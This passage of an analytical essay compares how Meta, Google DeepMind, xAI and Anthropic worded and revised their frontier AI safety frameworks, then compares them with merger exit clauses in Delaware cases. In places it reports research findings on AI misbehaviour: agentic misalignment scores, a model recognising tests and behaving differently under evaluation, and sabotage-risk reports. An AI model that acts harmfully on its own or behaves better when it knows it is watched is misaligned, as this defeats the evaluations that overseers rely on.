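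The new promise is stronger in some ways. It covers development as well as deployment, calls for a safety margin, and adds large-scale manipulation to the listed dangers. By using judgment, the company can also consider evidence that a single score misses. But the company now decides for itself whether the condition is met, whereas outsiders could verify the old threshold. They can no longer object, as they did over Grok Code Fast 1, that a model fails a published threshold.

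### "Uniquely enable"

Meta's (2025) framework, published in February, set no numerical limit for its most serious category, "critical". A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned form of release. A threat scenario is a step on the way to a catastrophe, such as a small group with little skill becoming able to carry out complex biological work. Meta would stop developing a critical model until it had found adequate safeguards. A leadership team made the final decision on a release, relying on experts' deliberation because Meta thought the science of testing was too immature for fixed numbers.

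Meta explained that a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This compares the model with everything else that an attacker could use. Let M be Meta's model, let E be all other available tools, and let F(E) mean that someone can carry out the scenario with E. The condition is then

F(E + M) ∧ ¬F(E)

In words, the scenario is possible with the model and impossible without it. The condition can change from true to false as follows:

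1. Meta builds M, and no other tool is good enough. F(E + M) is true and F(E) is false, so M uniquely enables the scenario and Meta has to stop if it can't reduce the risk.
2. A rival releases R, which is as capable as M. R is now part of E.
3. Somebody could carry out the scenario with R alone, so F(E) is true and the condition is false.

M has the same weights and test scores throughout. If the rival used the same condition, it could cite M just as Meta cites R, and neither company would have to stop, even though there would be two dangerous models instead of one.

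The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asks whether Meta meant "uniquely" this way and calls the wording unclear. Meta's glossary supports the comparative reading, at least for the next level down. A model was "high" risk if it gave significant uplift, meaning it made an attacker much better at the task. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, including textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". Under a narrower reading, a rival's well-guarded model wouldn't count as available to an attacker. Meta's duty to stop would then depend on how good the rival's safeguards were, which outsiders would find even harder to check than what the model can do.

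Rivals could affect Meta's promise in two other places. The framework covered a catastrophic outcome only if it was "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources. Its glossary limited the term "frontier AI" to models that exceed the most advanced ones, although the introduction also included models that match them.

The case for Meta's "uniquely enable" condition is that a model poses little marginal risk if a rival's model already gives attackers what they need. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a threshold based on capability alone can miss how people would actually use a system. Meta's condition would also have bound whichever company reached a dangerous capability first, when restraint is likely to achieve the most.

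But a second source of a dangerous ability can still add a lot of danger. Meta planned to keep releasing model weights openly, and people who have the weights can remove safeguards that a rival could keep in place by running its model on its own servers. A condition based only on whether the scenario is already possible doesn't account for how much easier, cheaper or safer the new model makes it for the attacker.

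### Meta's new wording, and its first case

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. According to its change log, the main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model can be a material factor even if its rivals are too. Meta also rewrote the "net new" test, which now depends on whether the outcome is possible without general-purpose AI, so a rival's model can no longer remove an outcome from the framework. But the definition of an uplift study still includes existing AI models, so at least one kind of evidence depends on what rivals have released.

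"Uniquely enable" survives in half of the critical threshold. A model is now critical if

(developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario) ∨ (deploying it could uniquely enable one ∧ Meta can't mitigate the risk)

The trigger is thus broader than before. Much of the apparent weakening in the required action is only a change of labels, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk ones. "Stop until the risk is mitigated" and "continue only if the risk is mitigated" impose the same requirement, and the 2025 text already allowed work to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards. The table of thresholds does use looser wording, allowing development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", though elsewhere Meta promises to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

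Meta now names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who assign a model to a level, based on tests run before safeguards are in place. The teams that train the models can't see certain tests, which makes it harder to train a model specifically to pass them.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, records a case in which the trigger was met. Meta could not rule out that its new model, Muse Spark, would materially contribute to its chemical and biological threat scenarios, and rated the model high risk before safeguards. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring for persistent misuse, and tested the result. It concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" and released the model in its assistant, Meta AI. Meta kept the same ratings when it later added a mode for longer reasoning,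 according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

Meta took the promised action, but it might have added similar safeguards without any framework, so the case is only modest evidence that the promise binds. It is better evidence that the wording matters. On the virology test for which xAI's draft gave an expert average of 22.1 percent, Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9. Because rivals scored about the same, Meta could easily have found under the old wording that its model enabled nothing uniquely. Under the new wording, the rivals' scores were no reason to rate the model's risk lower.

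The new framework also gives some example limits for test scores. Meta's report contains results for Muse Spark and for three competing models on what appear to be the same tests:

| Test | Meta's example limit | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER (refusing dangerous biology requests) | At least 80% | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | At least 40% | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
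| Agentic Misalignment (harmful conduct when acting on its own) | At most 50% | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Meta's competitors never agreed to these limits, but their scores show how demanding the limits are. Muse Spark stays within the misalignment limit by 2.3 points, while two rivals' models score zero. Meta published the limit on April 7 and the score three weeks later, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta already knew roughly what the model would score when it chose the limit. This is a single narrow pass, unlike the cluster that Dichev and Skinner found among borrowers, and it may be a coincidence.

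Meta's honesty limit is even looser. If its MASK score is the share of cases in which a model doesn't lie, a model could lie 60 percent of the time and still pass, compared with 50 percent under xAI's old limit. Meta calls the misalignment and honesty limits illustrative and applies them only once a model has reached certain abilities. It treats the results as one input into a "holistic assessment" that outsiders can't check, although they can check the numbers themselves.

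A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use, which makes any trigger based on a score less reliable. Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark independently, found the highest rate of test recognition it had seen. Meta's follow-up found that this recognition affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

### Alarms at Google DeepMind

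Google DeepMind starts from what a model can do, regardless of what its rivals can do. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm without safeguards. The framework sets these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research.

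Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level because a model could pass the level between two assessments. Staff run "early warning evaluations", which test a model on specific threat scenarios, and combine the results with experts' views. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company must assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Because an alert first requires an investigation rather than a halt, the company has less reason to avoid declaring one.

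Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also let the company adjust an alert threshold if progress was so fast that the safety margin had become too small. The April 2026 version keeps that power and adds that the company may update the threshold when a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model's risks are acceptable and that it is still far from the critical level. A threshold that models repeatedly reach too early does need to be changed, but the company itself decides whether they reached it too early.

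If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company compares it with other models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One consideration is what abilities and safeguards other public models have. If others are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons, the marginal risk of its own release is probably low. Security against theft of the weights can be acceptable in any of several ways:

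(recommended level reached) ∨ (security otherwise judged adequate) ∨ (benefits of releasing the weights judged to outweigh the risks)

The company can therefore choose the least demanding option, for instance by judging its security adequate because it matches that of comparable models.

Meta's old framework and Google DeepMind's both contain relative-position conditions. Under Meta's, a rival's release could make the trigger false, which left Meta with no obligation. Under Google DeepMind's, a rival's release can reduce the required safeguards but can't change the finding that a model has reached a critical level. The company must still prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, so it at least has to write down that it relied on a competitor's weakness.

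The comparison could still lower standards step by step. Suppose two companies have models at a critical level and each accepts whatever the other does. If one drops a safeguard, the other may decide that dropping it too adds little risk, and the first can then use the same argument to drop another. The total danger grows even though the companies judge each step to be small. Stelling and colleagues warned of this kind of decline.

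Google DeepMind also wrote in both versions that some safeguards protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This describes when safeguards are effective and doesn't by itself release the company from any commitment. But if even one relevant organization provides less protection, the company could use the statement to argue for doing less itself.

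In the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that had reached a critical level was acceptable if, "for example", certain conditions held. The 2026 version drops "for example", which makes the list firmer, but it still uses "if" rather than "only if". Read strictly, a promise to accept a model if its safeguards are sufficient doesn't include a promise to reject it if they aren't. Google DeepMind probably means to promise both, and it describes the conditions as required, but xAI and Meta now write "only".

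Other changes in April 2026 made the framework stricter. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear below the critical levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, so the wording has lasted less than eight months on average.

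### Easy to check, close to harm

Comparisons of frameworks go out of date quickly. All three companies have rewritten their frameworks since METR compared them in December 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute raised Meta from sixth to fourth place in its safety index and lowered xAI from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. The index covers six areas of company conduct, so the wording of the frameworks can explain only part of these changes.

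The conditions themselves differ both in what an outsider would need to check them and in how closely they track the danger:

| Condition | What an outsider needs to check it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025: dishonest less than half the time on MASK | Access to the model and a public test | Lying under pressure |
| xAI, 2025: answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | xAI's private questions and a rule about jailbreaks | Whether safeguards withhold weapons knowledge |
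| Meta, 2025: uniquely enables a threat scenario | Knowledge of every other tool an attacker could use | Whether this model makes an attack possible |
| Meta, 2026: solves 75% of simple hacking challenges in some category | The model and the set of challenges | Basic hacking skill |
| Meta, 2026: produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software | The attack code and a copy of the software | Ability to carry out part of a real attack |
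| Google DeepMind: reaches a critical capability level | The company's tests and its experts' reasoning | Ability to cause severe harm |

The conditions that are easiest to check tend to be the weakest indicators of danger. Anyone with access to a model can run MASK, but a model that lies under pressure may be harmless, and an honest one may give excellent advice on weapons. Knowing whether a model has reached a critical capability level would be much more useful, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

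The pattern has exceptions. "Uniquely enable" was the hardest condition in the table to check, yet it was also a poor measure of danger, because a model could stop meeting it without becoming any less capable. Meta's test for a working attack is close to the harm and fairly easy to check, because the code either breaks into the software or doesn't, though people might disagree about which flaws count as critical.

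A weak test can also be useful if a developer treats only one of its possible results as conclusive. Meta begins with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75 percent in every category, Meta concludes that its hacking risk is moderate or lower. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and holds back that deployment until realistic tests have been run. Allowing ten attempts makes the test sensitive, since a model with only a 13 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge about 75 percent of the time. As with the written biology questions that Karnofsky described, a low score is informative even though a high one proves little. By contrast, meeting xAI's limit on MASK ruled out very little.

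Such a screen no longer distinguishes between models once they all fail it. On Cybench, which Meta gives as an example of simple hacking challenges, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 percent on a single attempt and Muse Spark solved 65 percent. Muse Spark solved none of the ten scenarios in a harder test, CyScenarioBench, and Meta rated its hacking risk moderate or lower. For current models, the risk rating therefore depends on the realistic tests, which cost more and are harder for outsiders to repeat.

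Thresholds for hacking can be both checkable and relevant because a developer can let a model attack a copy of real software on an isolated network without hurting anyone. For biological weapons, developers have only the indirect tests that Karnofsky listed, so how far a threshold can be both checkable and relevant depends more on the quality of those tests than on the drafter's skill.

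## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to February 2026

Anthropic has had to apply a biological weapons threshold using only those indirect tests. In May 2025 it switched on the safeguards it had promised in September 2023 for models past the threshold, although nobody had shown that any of its models had crossed it. By February 2026 Anthropic had changed the promise's trigger, required action and release clause, and then dropped its general promise to pause.

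### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could do either of two things: substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or succeed at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. If Anthropic became able to build such a model before it could protect it, it would pause training or delay the release:

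(either ability ∧ safeguards not ready) → pause

Anthropic wanted its tests to give early warning. It would run them every three months and whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without improvements in technique. Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model fell just short of the trigger at one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be only two thirds of the dangerous level.

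If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

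Anthropic measured the danger of its models against what people could learn from sources such as search engines and textbooks, excluding rivals' models. It might move a model down a level if dangerous information became more widely available, but not if it became available through other companies' language models. A footnote explained that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model would not make a similar risk from Anthropic's acceptable. Meta's "uniquely enable" condition did the opposite, since a rival's release could make it false.

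The policy had one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defense. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

### Late tests and new rules

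A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and, in October 2024, disclosed several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tests without amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

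Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques matter most, because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities can fail to show that the model has reached a threshold. The three-day delay is trivial, and it is recognizable as a breach only because Anthropic had set a deadline.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts. The company said that the old schedule had made teams test often rather than well, and that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic dealt with two of its lapses by relaxing the rules it had broken. It also turned the self-copying trigger into a "checkpoint". Reaching it required further testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically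 triggered ASL-3 safeguards.

The 2024 version made the main trigger easier to meet. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. But the new version also made the promise easier to escape:

| | Emergency exception, 2023 | Release clause, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state | Any other frontier developer that passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
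| How bad it must be | Global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops the actor | The developer's actions pose a serious risk to the world |
| Why Anthropic may loosen its rules | AI would help in the defense | Anthropic's own models would add little to the risk |
| What Anthropic must do | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate |

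A single careless rival was now enough to justify weaker safeguards. The argument about marginal risk was also new, and Anthropic had rejected a very similar one in the 2023 footnote. The rest of the policy didn't change to match. Anthropic still measured weapons risk against the online resources of 2023, so a rival's model couldn't make the trigger's condition false. It could only give Anthropic grounds to lower the safeguards that the trigger required, much as it can under Google DeepMind's framework.

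Both exceptions appear under the rules for amending the policy. They describe changes Anthropic might make, rather than exemptions a manager could claim. The board had to approve any change, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy.

The pause remained, with more detailed terms. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no such measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It also would not train an equally capable model until its security met the standard.

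### A trigger that fired without proof

The weapons threshold in the 2024 version was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had this ability, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

The evidence fell in Karnofsky's grey zone. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but that those tests could not show that the risk was high.

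A made-up example shows why such evidence triggers an "unless ruled out" promise but not an "if shown" promise. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance, before testing, that a model could really help an amateur build a weapon. Every dangerous model passes the quick test, but so do 60 percent of harmless ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.16

That is far from showing the danger, but hardly anyone would call a one-in-six chance of helping to build a weapon ruled out.

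Longer studies didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic's wording kept the safeguards on in the meantime, whereas an "if shown" promise would have kept them off. An "unless ruled out" promise also gives a company a reason to fund good studies, because it needs them to avoid or lift its obligations. Under "if shown", studies can only add to those obligations.

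Anthropic had anticipated this situation. In a footnote to the 2024 version, it wrote that there might be a long period when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk, and so it would choose to add the safeguards.

Karnofsky gives the best evidence that the promise bound Anthropic. He believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something very like the policy. Its researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because of the policy's pressure to resist jailbreaks. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and decide whom to exempt. Many of the people involved had other priorities.

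Karnofsky isn't sure that all this was worth the effort. He works for Anthropic, but he spent about a year pushing to replace the old policy, so he had less reason than most of his colleagues to exaggerate its successes. When the trigger fired, Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3, as the policy required, at a reasonable cost, and nobody had to pause.

### The footnote about insiders

Shortly before the activation, Anthropic narrowed one of the safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard required strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal model weights, and in 2024 these included the company's own employees. A footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, with or without state involvement.

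This left the weapons threshold unchanged. But Anthropic had to pause only if its safeguards weren't ready, so an easier security standard made a required pause less likely.

In its log, Anthropic calls the amendment a minor revision and describes the new wording without explaining why it was needed. Karnofsky later said that people at the company had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorized access to the weights be unable to steal them, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time available. Others had always had a lower bar in mind.

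Critics see Anthropic as changing a requirement it was about to have to meet. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doesn't mention this footnote but lists among the policy's failures that its requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". Both the timing and the text fit that complaint, because on a plain reading the 2024 standard covered attacks by a sophisticated employee acting alone. Karnofsky may be right that Anthropic could not have met such a standard in time, but in that case Anthropic had promised more than it could do.

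### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. A model would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

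Under the 2024 version, Anthropic could rule out the research threshold by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model can do them, somebody has to judge instead whether it could do a whole job.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Publishing this report was close to what Anthropic would have had to do if it had declared the threshold crossed.

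The same "unless ruled out" rule thus had different results for biology and for AI research. Even under a strict standard of proof, a company can still be the judge of whether it has met a condition, as Anthropic's leaders were when they decided whether they had ruled the ability out. thezvi thought that with Opus 4.6 the company relied mostly on whether its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. The extra report counts in Anthropic's favor, since a company that only wanted to avoid the threshold could have announced its finding and stopped there.

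Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 has a single AI research threshold, set where AI R&D-5 had been. A model reaches it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic also stopped promising the affirmative case. Karnofsky had been advocating the rewrite since February 2025, and Opus 4.6 didn't prompt it. But because of the change, outsiders never found out what Anthropic would have done once it could no longer rule out the lower level.

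### Dropping the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind, only to delay in certain situations that depend on its rivals. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

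Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company calls this a collective action problem. Karnofsky supports the new policy but describes the situation differently. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each company would prefer that everybody slow down and rushes only because it expects the others to. If he is right, Anthropic can't get those companies to hold back by promising to do so itself, and only regulation could stop them.

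The ambiguous evidence made pausing alone look even less useful. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but a finding of "we can't rule it out" persuaded few people. Besides worrying about crying wolf, Karnofsky expects that a pause on such evidence would probably help Anthropic's rivals raise money and recruit.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that its models had crossed the next thresholds. People at the company generally thought the policy's higher levels required protection against theft by state-backed programs. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Karnofsky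 saw no plausible way to reach the required protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It added further thresholds in March 2025, but in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. It could have defined them to be easy to meet, but says it chose not to because that would have undermined the policy's intent. So for the most dangerous models, the old promise described in detail the capabilities that would trigger safeguards, but left the safeguards themselves unfinished.

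Williams and Freund compare the new policy with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its influence. Or it could have kept the promise and later invoked the release clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer openly changing the policy to either alternative, but they also think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, such a release would have been a public breach and might have drawn in regulators. The same reaction is unlikely if Anthropic admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and then justifies the release.

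They also worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. In *Time*'s coverage, quoted by thezvi, Painter raises a related concern that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

The angriest objections are about trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company could not back out of the policy. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, disputed parts of this but agreed that the company and many employees, including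 himself, had initially made the commitments sound far more binding than they turned out to be.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause only because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but thought people who break promises should be held accountable. Karnofsky was frustrated that outsiders treated the policy as unchangeable, and would have proposed a far less ambitious first version if he had foreseen this. thezvi replied that public anger at a broken promise was the enforcement mechanism. Voluntary promises have few others, so a company that asks people not to mind when it loosens a promise is asking them to give up one of the main ways of enforcing it.

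### Was the promise always conditional?

Several defenders of the change argue that Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to, because the old promise had always been conditional. Williams and Freund cite the release clause as one reason they worry less than others about the loss of the pause, but they also note that the clause was much narrower in the original policy. For the first thirteen months, Anthropic would have been released only in an extreme emergency involving something like a rogue state, not because a commercial rival had worse safeguards.

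In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and called their provision for a pause perhaps their most notable aspect. In 2023 it also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic on LessWrong that the conditions for pausing were very clear. He still maintains that they were, and that he never claimed the company wouldn't change them.

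From October 2024 the promise depended on rivals, but only through a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 describes the old policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description omits the footnote, but it shows how Anthropic understood the main promise.

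Karnofsky has a better claim to consistency than Anthropic does, because he had written publicly about escape clauses since 2023. But the only escape clauses in Anthropic's first policy were the emergency exception and the power to amend it. Almost any company can amend its own policies, so if that power makes a promise conditional, almost no company policy contains an unconditional promise.

Anthropic never invoked the release clause. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, having to pause while less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen. Invoking the clause would have required Anthropic to identify a developer whose conduct seriously endangered the world, admit that its own models added to the danger, and lobby for regulation, whereas it could amend the policy by getting its board's approval, consulting the trust, and publicly recording the changes.

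## Exit clauses that rest on a party's own judgement

Under its old release clause, Anthropic would have judged for itself whether a rival's conduct put the world at serious risk. Merger contracts and treaties contain equally broad exit clauses, and parties have often tried to use them. A buyer that backs out of a merger may have to convince a court that it was entitled to, whereas a state can generally leave an arms control treaty without having to convince anyone.

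### Material adverse change

A buyer often pays for a company months after agreeing to purchase it, because regulators and shareholders have to approve the deal first. A material adverse change clause (many contracts say "effect" instead of "change") lets the buyer withdraw if the company's business deteriorates badly enough in the meantime. The clause rarely sets a numerical threshold. When the chemical company Hexion agreed in 2007 to buy its competitor Huntsman, the trigger was anything "materially adverse to the financial condition, business, or results of operations" of Huntsman.

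The contract then made exceptions for events that came from the general economy or affected the whole chemical industry. But such an event counted after all if it had a disproportionate effect on Huntsman compared with other chemical companies. Let A mean that something has badly damaged the target company, G that the cause was general, and D that it hit the target disproportionately. The buyer may walk away if

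A ∧ (¬G ∨ D)

The buyer bears the risk of a bad year for the whole industry, and the seller bears the risk of its own troubles. General events counted "only to the extent" that their effect on the target was disproportionate. If earnings fell by 30 percent across the industry and by 50 percent at the target, the buyer could probably rely only on the extra 20 points, which would have to be serious enough on their own.

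D is a relative-position condition, like Meta's old test of whether its model "uniquely" enabled a threat. Courts can apply it because listed companies publish accounts, each side can hire experts to compare them, and a judge can choose between the experts. Hexion relied heavily on D when it tried to leave the Huntsman deal in 2008, and its expert placed Huntsman in the bottom tenth of the industry on most measures. The judge, Stephen Lamb, never had to decide whether this was right, because D only brings back events that the exceptions removed. If A is false, how the target compares with its rivals doesn't matter.

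### Buyers in court

Lamb sat on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many American merger disputes. His colleague Leo Strine had set the standard for A seven years earlier, in *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2001). The chicken company Tyson had won an auction for IBP, the largest American beef producer, at $30 a share. A severe winter then hurt both companies, IBP's quarterly earnings fell 64 percent, and Tyson's founder decided to abandon the deal.

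The clause in Tyson's contract had no exceptions for industry-wide events, so as written it was broader than Hexion's. Strine interpreted it more narrowly, reasoning that a company that buys another as a long-term investment should care about earning power over years, which one bad winter did not threaten. Tyson had also raised its bid by $4 a share after learning of most of IBP's problems, including an accounting fraud at a subsidiary. Strine concluded that Tyson was suffering from "buyer's regret" and ordered it to complete the purchase, which it did that September.

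Hexion's evidence was no better. Huntsman's earnings for the first half of 2008 were 19.9 percent lower than a year earlier, and its forecast for the full year had dropped from $1.289 billion to $879 million. But the contract expressly stated that Huntsman did not guarantee its forecasts, and Lamb required a decline lasting years rather than months. He also put the burden of proof on the party seeking to be excused, so any doubt counted against Hexion.

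Laster (2008), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Directs Hexion/Huntsman Merger To Go Forward*, reported that the damages Hexion owed could exceed the $325 million termination fee in the contract because it had "knowingly and intentionally" broken its own promises. Lamb ordered Hexion to carry out its obligations, but the contract did not allow him to order it to close the deal. The banks then refused to lend the money, and the merger collapsed. The promise to buy still made leaving very expensive, as Hexion and its owner, the private equity firm Apollo, settled with Huntsman for $1 billion.

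For the next ten years, no Delaware court released a buyer on this ground. Slack and Glasser (2018) report in *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius* that many deal lawyers came to believe none ever would. Travis Laster, who by then had become a judge on the same court, then released one.

Fresenius, a German healthcare company, agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds “Material Adverse Effect” Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018) puts the value of the deal at $4.75 billion. Akorn reaffirmed its forecast for the year on the day it signed. In the next quarter, its revenue was 29 percent lower than a year earlier and its operating income 84 percent lower. Its EBITDA, a measure of earnings, fell by 55 percent over the full year.

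Laster (2018), in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, found that Akorn's decline met the standard that Tyson and Hexion had failed to meet. The decline had already lasted a year and showed no sign of ending. Its main causes, unexpected competition for Akorn's best products and the loss of an important contract, were particular to Akorn, so the exceptions for general events did not apply. Akorn would also have failed the comparison with its peers, because analysts had cut their forecasts of its 2018 earnings by more than 60 percent since the signing, against about 15 percent for similar companies.

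Fresenius's second ground was that Akorn had broken drug regulators' rules on keeping reliable data, after assuring Fresenius in the contract that it complied with them. Anonymous letters alleged the violations, and an investigation found serious and widespread problems. Laster estimated that the problems would cost about $900 million, or 21 percent of the $4.3 billion that Fresenius had agreed to pay for the shares, and judged that amount material too. Fresenius could prove all this, instead of having only the letters, because it had bargained for access to Akorn's staff and records between signing and closing.

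Akorn's lawyers argued that Fresenius simply regretted the deal. Laster found some evidence for this, including about a week in which Fresenius pursued a slower route to antitrust approval than it had promised. But he found that Fresenius soon reversed course, and that unexpected events at Akorn justified its second thoughts. The trial lasted five days, with 1,892 exhibits and testimony from 54 depositions. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result in December 2018.

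A judge who can read the buyer's internal messages has a fair chance of telling an honest use of a vague clause from a pretext. Rulings also affect deals that never reach a court. Slack and Glasser expected the Akorn decision to help buyers renegotiate the price before closing, much as a lender gains a say in what a borrower does when the borrower breaches a covenant.

### The hotels

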